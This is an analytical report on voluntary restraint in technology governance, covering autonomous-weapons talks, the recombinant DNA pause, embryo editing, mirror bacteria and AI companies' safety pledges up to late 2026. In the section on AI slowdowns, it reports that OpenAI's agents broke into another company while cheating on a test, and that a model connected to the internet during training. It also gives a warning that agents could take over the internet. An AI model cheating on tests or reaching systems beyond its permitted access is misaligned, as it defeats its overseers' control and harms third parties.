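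Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, most countries backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had marked every important part as disputed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said that members would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to these words. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

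Members have until 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus. Under the mandate, the experts may recommend making it a binding protocol, according to Anews in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement because a treaty is still possible. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that governments had decided it was enough to talk about the issue "for the 14th year", according to the Los Angeles Times in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

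Accounts differ on how far Russia acted alone. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible. *Росія не зняла заперечень*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, reports that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept. It also lists France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, whereas WGCU names both among those calling for binding rules. The two countries may have favoured a timetable for rules in principle but resisted the particular treaty on offer. The great powers were not united, since China was apparently open to a new protocol.

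The outcome fits Underdal's law, since the least willing government set the limit on what could be agreed. The others also made concessions before knowing whether Russia would accept anything, and each weaker draft became the starting point for the next round. Holding out in the landmine talks carried a risk of exclusion, but here Russia risked only another two years of meetings.

### Would a treaty outside the forum help?

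Several campaigners want willing countries to repeat the landmine process for autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch points out that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, and the cluster munition talks confirm this. With about 100 countries in favour, the group would be larger than the one that met in Ottawa in 1996.

A quick treaty on autonomous weapons would initially leave out several of the countries doing most to develop them. Most landmine victims lived in countries that were not great powers and whose own governments or armed groups had laid the mines, so those governments could reduce the harm by changing their own conduct. Fewer countries can build the most advanced autonomous weapons. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would at first depend mostly on stigma, and the recent history of landmines suggests that stigma weakens when a government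 feels threatened.

The case for an outside treaty is stronger if the technology spreads. Human rights groups quoted by WGCU warn that it is becoming cheap and easy to use. If dozens of armies could soon buy such weapons, a treaty that kept most of them from doing so would prevent real harm even without the great powers. Member states could also refuse to export parts. Governments that have not yet built an arsenal have less to give up, which is a reason to act before the weapons are common.

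Checking compliance would be difficult in either kind of treaty. Inspectors can count mines as soldiers destroy them, but a drone that needs a human operator's approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the requirement. Countries that keep their promise might therefore be unable to prove it, the problem that undermined the Biological Weapons Convention. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross favours, would at least give investigators something to look for after an attack, though they would still have to establish whether a person had chosen the target.

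### Declarations on military AI

Governments can avoid the veto by writing a declaration that each country is free to sign or ignore. They have tried this since 2023 at a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. About 60 countries endorsed a short statement in The Hague in 2023, and about as many endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both, but China endorsed only the first.

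The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, produced a more specific text in February 2026, and support fell. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, as The Straits Times reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The signatories included the United Kingdom, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The declaration has 20 principles, among them human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Countries would share information about how they oversee military AI only where consistent with national security.

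Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Delegates also mentioned tension between the United States and its European allies, so the lower number doesn't reflect only opposition to the principles. The American position had also changed outside this process. In November 2025, the United States and Russia opposed two UN resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution on military AI passed by 166 votes to 5, and the one on the risks of AI in nuclear weapons control systems passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

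The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said at the summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. The dilemma applies to some of the principles more than others. An unreliable weapon can kill the people using it, so an army gains from testing its weapons and training its soldiers whatever its enemies do, and needn't wait for China or the United States. The dilemma is harder to avoid when the principle is to keep a person in charge of each decision to attack. If machines can react faster than people, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and a promise from 35 countries gives it little protection if its likely enemy hasn't signed.

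## Scientists who restrained their own research

Scientists compete with one another as countries do, but a laboratory that pauses its work risks losing a discovery rather than a war. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and by June 1976 the US government had issued rules that allowed most of them to go ahead. Scientists have since tried to restrain the editing of human embryos and the creation of mirror-image bacteria, but the results of those efforts are less settled.

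### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have spliced together from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Biologists expected great benefits for medicine but worried that bacteria carrying cancer-causing genes or antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and spread.

In spring 1974 the Stanford biologist Paul Berg and a few colleagues met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to discuss the danger. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, quotes one of them, David Baltimore, who recalled that the simplest scenarios they could write down "were frightening enough" for them not to want some experiments done at all. The group published an open letter in three leading journals asking scientists to voluntarily put off the riskiest experiments until the field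 had dealt with these concerns.

About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that research should continue under precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US guidelines of June 1976 drew heavily on these recommendations and covered all research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to the sealed laboratories used for the deadliest germs. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

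The NIH loosened the guidelines at the start of 1979 and several more times over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed no special approval. Researchers tested the danger directly, since a lack of accidents did not prove that it was small. In one experiment they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

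Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reports that people widely regard the episode as a success, and quotes Berg's later statement that the pause was "universally observed" in universities and industry. Berg is not a neutral source, because he had led the call for the pause, and nobody was inspecting laboratories to check compliance.

### Why two years were enough

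In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, which he feared could lead to a bomb, but some refused. He then suggested that journals delay printing each paper but record its date, so that its authors would get credit for the discovery. This plan was also voluntary and proved hard to organise. Partial adoption of the norm alerted the people it was meant to keep uninformed. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that Soviet physicists noticed when fission papers grew scarce in the main American journal, took this as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to take fission seriously.

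The biologists had several advantages besides working in peacetime. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The NIH paid for much of the American research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. Little money was at stake yet. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in 1974, but Genentech, the first company built on it, was founded only in 1976, about two months before the guidelines appeared.

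The graded precautions also gave most researchers a reason to support the rules. Biologists working with harmless genes could resume work quickly, whereas the whole field would have opposed a blanket ban. Researchers also had a personal reason to be careful, because an escaped microbe would probably have infected laboratory staff first. The main risk of pausing was that a rival might publish first, and that risk disappeared if the rival paused too. The situation was therefore close to the assurance game described earlier, in which a believable promise is enough to secure cooperation.

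But competition soon made the rules harder to keep. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. If companies had been trying to clone the same gene three years earlier, Berg's letter might have received less support.

### What Asilomar left out

Nearly everyone at Asilomar was a life scientist, although some lawyers, officials and journalists attended. The organisers limited the agenda to accidental hazards and set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. The narrow agenda probably helped them finish. Biologists could agree in a few days on how to contain a microbe, but they had no special authority to decide whether anyone should genetically engineer people, and they were unlikely to settle that question in the same time.

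The public demanded a say anyway. On the evening that officials announced the NIH guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a hearing on whether Harvard and MIT could do the research in his city. A board of citizens, doctors and researchers then held public meetings twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not produce rules the city council would accept. In February 1977 the council unanimously adopted an ordinance stricter than the federal guidelines, with a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. Several other cities held similar debates.

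Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust, and they credit the ordinance with helping Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. The city might have become one anyway, since it has two of the world's leading universities. But the hearings clearly did not drive the industry away, and they took less than eight months. In Cambridge, at least, consulting many more people added little time and produced a stronger rule.

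### Editing human embryos

The question Asilomar had set aside became urgent after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for editing genes. Doctors can use it on a patient's blood cells without affecting the patient's children. Heritable editing, however, changes sperm, eggs or embryos, so any child born from them can pass the changes on.

In early 2015 three groups of scientists called for moratoriums within a few weeks of each other, but the Center for Genetics and Society's *Calling for “More than a Moratorium” on Human Germline Modification* points out that they did not agree on what to stop. In December the American, British and Chinese academies of science held a summit in Washington. Its closing statement, in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called any clinical use of heritable editing "irresponsible" until researchers had resolved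 the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour of the particular use. The statement did not specify who would judge whether these conditions had been met.

Expert bodies have changed their emphasis several times since then.

| Year | Body | Position on heritable editing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First international summit | Irresponsible until it is safe and society broadly agrees |
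| 2017 | US academies | Might be permissible one day, for serious diseases only |
| 2018 | Second summit | Still irresponsible, but time to define a path towards trials |
| 2020–21 | US and British academies; World Health Organization | Criteria and oversight, with no outright call for a moratorium |
| 2023 | Third summit | "Unacceptable at this time" |
| 2025 | Three cell and gene therapy organisations | Ten-year moratorium |

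The 2017 report worried people who wanted firm limits on editing heritable human genes. KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) describes the report as countering a long-standing taboo. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the panel, insisted that the report did not allow enhancement of healthy people, but Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society doubted that this limit would hold.

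In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the organisers learned that one of their invited speakers had already broken the norm. He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, had edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls had been born. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) said that the procedure "failed to conform with international norms" and lacked an adequate medical reason. A third edited child was reportedly born some months later.

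He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. The scientists who wrote the 2015 statement had no means of punishing anyone.

In March 2019 Eric Lander and other prominent scientists proposed a global moratorium in which countries would voluntarily approve no clinical use of human germline editing for a fixed period. Laboratory research that did not lead to a pregnancy could continue. Biologists had accepted a similar request within months in 1974, but this time, Vermeer notes, many leading scientists called a moratorium unnecessary and unhelpful. Safety was no longer the only issue, and the field had no shared view of the ethics.

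### Did the norm fail?

The 2015 summit's statement on gene editing did not prevent the births of gene-edited babies. More signatures would probably not have helped, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the summit and two scientists at Chinese institutions had served on the committee that wrote the statement. By March 2018, more than 50 countries and organisations had produced at least 61 reports and statements on the ethics of gene editing. Vermeer counts the births as a failure of governance, particularly because other researchers knew of the experiment and did not stop it. Baltimore, who chaired the summit, said after the births that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

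The norm looks stronger when judged by what followed. Nobody of any standing defended the experiment as proper practice, and the punishment gave other researchers a reason not to copy it. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge, two of the summits' chairs, write in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that they know of no further attempts. They are reluctant to credit their own statements for this and admit that they cannot monitor laboratories worldwide. Another researcher, knowing that He was imprisoned, might repeat the experiment without announcing it.

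Few people may have been tempted to edit embryos to have children. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Early CRISPR was also poorly suited to this use because it cut both strands of the DNA, which could cause large unintended changes, even the loss of a whole chromosome.

That obstacle is shrinking. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports on two studies that altered human embryos with unprecedented precision using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA at a time. Scientists say major obstacles remain before anyone could do this safely in a pregnancy, but companies are already interested. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American startups that were considering embryo editing in 2025. One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026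 after its founders fell out, and one founder started another company with a similar aim.

About 70 countries prohibit heritable editing by law, so the restrictions have far more formal backing than recombinant DNA rules had in 1976, but a company could look for a country without a ban. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), South Africa's research ethics council published guidelines with a section on heritable editing in 2024, withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and is now consulting the public. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight in October 2026.

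The norm has probably deterred some people since 2018, but it has not yet faced a hard test. It rested mainly on the argument that editing was unsafe. If base editing becomes safe enough, opponents will have to rely on the 2015 statement's other condition, broad agreement in society, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Restraint or lack of interest?

When nobody pursues a technology, it is easy to mistake indifference for restraint. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three technologies that people avoided or adopted slowly despite their apparently enormous benefits.

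| Technology | Estimated benefit forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere | $1–10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1–10 billion | Climate scientists avoided the subject, and activists stopped small experiments |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Bans such as Italy's, and US safety rules that raised building costs about tenfold |
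| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test COVID vaccines | Vaccines more than a month earlier | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

These are rough estimates, and the first depends on the particles working without serious side effects. AI Impacts thinks social norms mattered in all three cases, but in different ways. Climate scientists treated research on cooling the planet as taboo, and few wanted to be associated with it. With nuclear power and vaccine trials, public anger over past disasters and abuses led to regulation, and breaking the regulations then became unthinkable for a respectable company. Regulators also had reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for rejecting something that would have gone well.

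Restraint can also reinforce itself. Because few countries were building reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, and the high costs became another reason not to build. Opponents of experiments on cooling the planet argued that nobody had shown the method to be safe, which was partly because the opponents themselves had stopped the experiments. Norms like these can block a useful technology as effectively as a dangerous one.

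AI Impacts' main doubt about its cases is whether anyone who could have acted was really tempted to. Faster vaccine trials could have saved many lives, but that doesn't show that the companies gave up much by obeying the norm. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more by selling their vaccines a month or two sooner.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected many more possible cases, and they vary in the same way. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Plans for nuclear-powered aircraft ended because of both danger and expense. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so even a mistaken belief in a ban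 can hold back a technology. But weavers had worked for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, and that delay wasn't due to restraint.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because abandoned projects leave fewer traces than weapons that armies built. But it is just as easy to overestimate it, because a list of things nobody built will include many that would never have worked, and their promoters' claims may be the only record of their value. Maas also includes cultural explanations, such as the idea that early American drivers preferred petrol cars to electric ones because petrol cars seemed more masculine, though poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Many of the other cases concern restraint by a single country, which would not have stopped a determined rival.

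One way to test whether scientists were restraining themselves is to see what they do once the barrier is removed. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, papers on the subject multiplied more than twentyfold in two years, so scientists had evidently been holding back. The same is true of recombinant DNA research, which laboratories took up eagerly once they had rules. Letters and budgets from the time can also be evidence of restraint if they show that someone had the means to go ahead, expected to gain and decided against it. The evidence on embryo editing is mixed. Companies became interested as the tools improved, which suggests that the earlier inactivity was partly due to the lack of a workable method.

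AI companies have also made voluntary pledges, but they expect to profit from the technology. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one that worked on climate research could take hold in a field where so many people have already invested their careers.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Biologists are now trying to establish a norm against making mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet been able to do. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. It would find less to eat than an ordinary bacterium, but the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. It could then cause deadly infections in many species and spread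 without natural limit.

A 1992 letter in Science warned that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, as Smith (2025) notes in *Opening remarks*, a talk at a US National Academies workshop. Researchers pursued mirror life anyway, but many of those who attended a US government-funded meeting on the subject in 2019 had changed their minds by 2024, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. That December, Kate Adamala and colleagues published a warning in Science with a 299-page technical report. Their position, as summarised in JCVI's *Researchers call global discussion about possible risks mirror bacteria*, is that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders to commit to not supporting the work (AAI, 2025). Several of the scientists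 were giving up their own hopes of making mirror bacteria.

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, but Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to a list of subjects that could be misused. In 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed an appeal against creating mirror life. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends a global forum to agree on red lines, and a UNESCO bioethics committee wants a worldwide moratorium.

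The US government went further on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous changes to biological agents, which a one-line footnote says include creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The policy appeared 34 years after the 1992 letter and 19 months after the warning in Science, slightly less time than the NIH took to issue its guidelines after Berg's letter. It also grew out of a wider presidential order on risky research, so the scientists' warning was not the only reason for its timing.

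A rule about federal grants doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, and the policy says that stopping all such research would require new legislation. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), and scientists disagree about whether to impose a ban at this stage.

Scientists would probably give up little by not making a living mirror bacterium, because it has little obvious use. Most of the medical promise lies in individual mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly and which cannot reproduce. Anyone who believed the warning would also have a selfish reason not to make the organism. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still expect that some people might try, because they dismiss the warning, think they can contain the organism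 or believe they could control it as a weapon.

A norm against making mirror bacteria works only if almost every capable laboratory follows it. If 50 laboratories could make mirror bacteria, and each independently had a 1% chance of doing so within ten years, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be about 39%. With only five capable laboratories, it would be about 5%. One breach of the norm on embryo editing affected three children, and governments could still respond. Kalra and colleagues warn that after a single successful experiment with mirror life, containment might already be impossible.

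They recommend that the United States work first with China and other leading scientific countries, through open collaboration and shared risk assessments, because an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. The July policy may make this harder because it forbids federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which Huxiu says include China. American and Chinese scientists could still meet and share their findings, but the United States would not pay for joint laboratory work in China.

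Scientists also disagree about how early to stop. Making useful mirror molecules requires many of the same techniques that making a mirror cell would. At a Geneva panel in June 2026, Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). The hosts of a September conference in Singapore prefer scrutiny that increases as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism (*Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, The Straits Times).

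The Singapore proposal resembles the graded precautions of 1976 and could win support for the same reason, since chemists working on drugs would have little to fear from it. The 2024 warning put mirror life at least ten years away, but it may come sooner. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota built a simple synthetic cell from non-living parts. The cell could copy its genome and divide for a few generations, though it was neither a mirror cell nor fully alive. Regulators will also find it harder to correct a mistake than the NIH did. In the 1970s, the NIH could relax its rules after mice exposed to recombinant bacteria stayed healthy, but nobody can test a mirror bacterium that way without first making one.

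## Commitments by AI companies since 2023

AI companies hope to make a lot of money from the technology they have promised to handle carefully, so their promises are a harder test of voluntary restraint than the biologists' pause of 1974. Among frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, the most widely adopted norm is to publish a safety policy and follow it. In September 2026, several of their leaders also said the industry should slow down, which would cost the companies much more than following a safety policy.

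### From one policy to a legal requirement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that under this policy, the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and promises not to release a model that is too risky until it has added enough safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then wrote their own policies. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

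| Date | Step | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes one | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes one, days before the Seoul summit | 3 |
| May 2024 | Companies promise in Seoul to publish policies | 16, later 20 |
| March 2025 | Seoul signatories that have published one | 12 of 20 |
| August 2025 | Companies sign the European Union's code of practice | About 25 |
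| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | Every large frontier developer |

The increase from 3 to 16 is in promises made, and a month after the deadline eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing. The European figure includes many smaller firms that the code's safety chapter doesn't cover. Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Signing the code is optional, but it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories with the most capable models must write a safety framework and follow it. California's law requires large developers to do much the same, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

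Some capable developers had not adopted the norm. The Chinese company DeepSeek did not mention safety tests when it released a new model in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them. But anyone can download its models and remove their safeguards, so a dangerous one would be impossible to recall.

### Did voluntary policies bring laws sooner?

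The dates provide little evidence that the companies' commitments sped up regulation. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in early December 2023, only Anthropic had published a frontier safety policy. California's governor vetoed a stricter safety bill in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, and signed the state's current law a year later.

The companies' policies shaped those laws, because legislators could require a document that the leading companies already produced. Downs and colleagues would call such laws shallow, which probably helped them pass, but the laws still gave companies more to lose by breaking a promise.

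In 2023 Anthropic said it would define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, but had not set out the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic added that it had at least defined the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. California's law still lets a company rewrite its policy, but requires it to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

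In 2023, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House that were to last until regulations covered the same issues. By December 2026, Congress had still passed no general law on frontier AI. The industry had pressed for a federal law to override state laws, but Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that supporters couldn't find even 50 votes in the Senate. The voluntary commitments may not have caused the delay, since Congress might have done just as little without them.

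### How well companies kept their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

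The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | 1 |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The paper gives an average score of 22.9% for the commitment to protect them, but the average could not exceed 21%, because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three criteria. The high score for labelling is also misleading, because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically.

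A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures private. The scores can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show whether a company did anything it wouldn't have done anyway.

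The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing practices better. If so, the commitments partly identified companies that were already careful rather than changing their behavior, which is the problem von Stein raised about treaties.

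### The call to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for a slowdown. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

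The signatories included chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A poll of preferences played a similar role in Andreoni's experiment, and five of six societies then abandoned their old norm. Those players all gained once everyone had switched, but an AI company might still gain by racing ahead of rivals that had slowed down.

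On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that in July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

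The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be easiest, followed by testing before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A general pause would be hardest.

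Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second step depended on other companies and the US government, and the third depended on rival governments. This order makes sense if companies are in a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues modelled, because a promise to be careful is worth little when nobody can check it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours and said that his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment for his company. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer of Musk's data centres. Altman later said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law before working on safety, but he gave no figure for how much the company would slow down.

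### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic acted on its unconditional promise within about a month. By 15 October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company computers and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR could publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

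The first results were hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, though it allowed METR to say so. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern in a race, but the removals leave readers relying largely on METR's judgment.

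Some evaluators are more independent than others. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to act as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* quotes an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

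OpenAI did less than Altman had promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the teams and choose which employees they speak to. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks there. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policy, which was the main job Amodei had in mind.

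On 29 September, between the promise and these agreements, OpenAI signed a weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, each company should have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors.

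OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for the accord and, according to thezvi, didn't mention Altman's pledge. Thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but not the pledge. The accord, a broad agreement reached in 17 days, may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to retreat from the stricter promise it had made alone.

### How much did anyone slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some work without waiting for a joint agreement. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them connected to the internet during training on 20 September, and resumed training 11 days later. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted a higher level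 of safety first and that no accident had prompted the delay. The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

These delays are short compared with the year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the six weeks, and OpenAI released new models in November. The two companies had shown that they could bear a brief delay alone, but they had not tested a long one.

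The conditional part of the plan had produced proposals but no agreed limit. OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text as training improves. *AI #196* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI asked others to do the same and suggested using the measure to set the pace. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and raising the limit as safety improves. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that they gave no number or date and named nobody to enforce the limit.

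In an essay published the same day, Amodei called for a federal law that would let the government block dangerous models and might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Eleven weeks after his first essay, the United States had no new law on the subject.

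### Rivals, investors and competition law

OpenAI has admitted that its September pause made it less competitive. According to Infobae, its revenue in late November was running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20% below its target for the quarter, and four of its computing contracts committed it to paying about $710 billion over several years. Three days after proposing limits on AI, Brockman reportedly told employees that revenue would be the company's "north star". Financial commitments this large give OpenAI a strong reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

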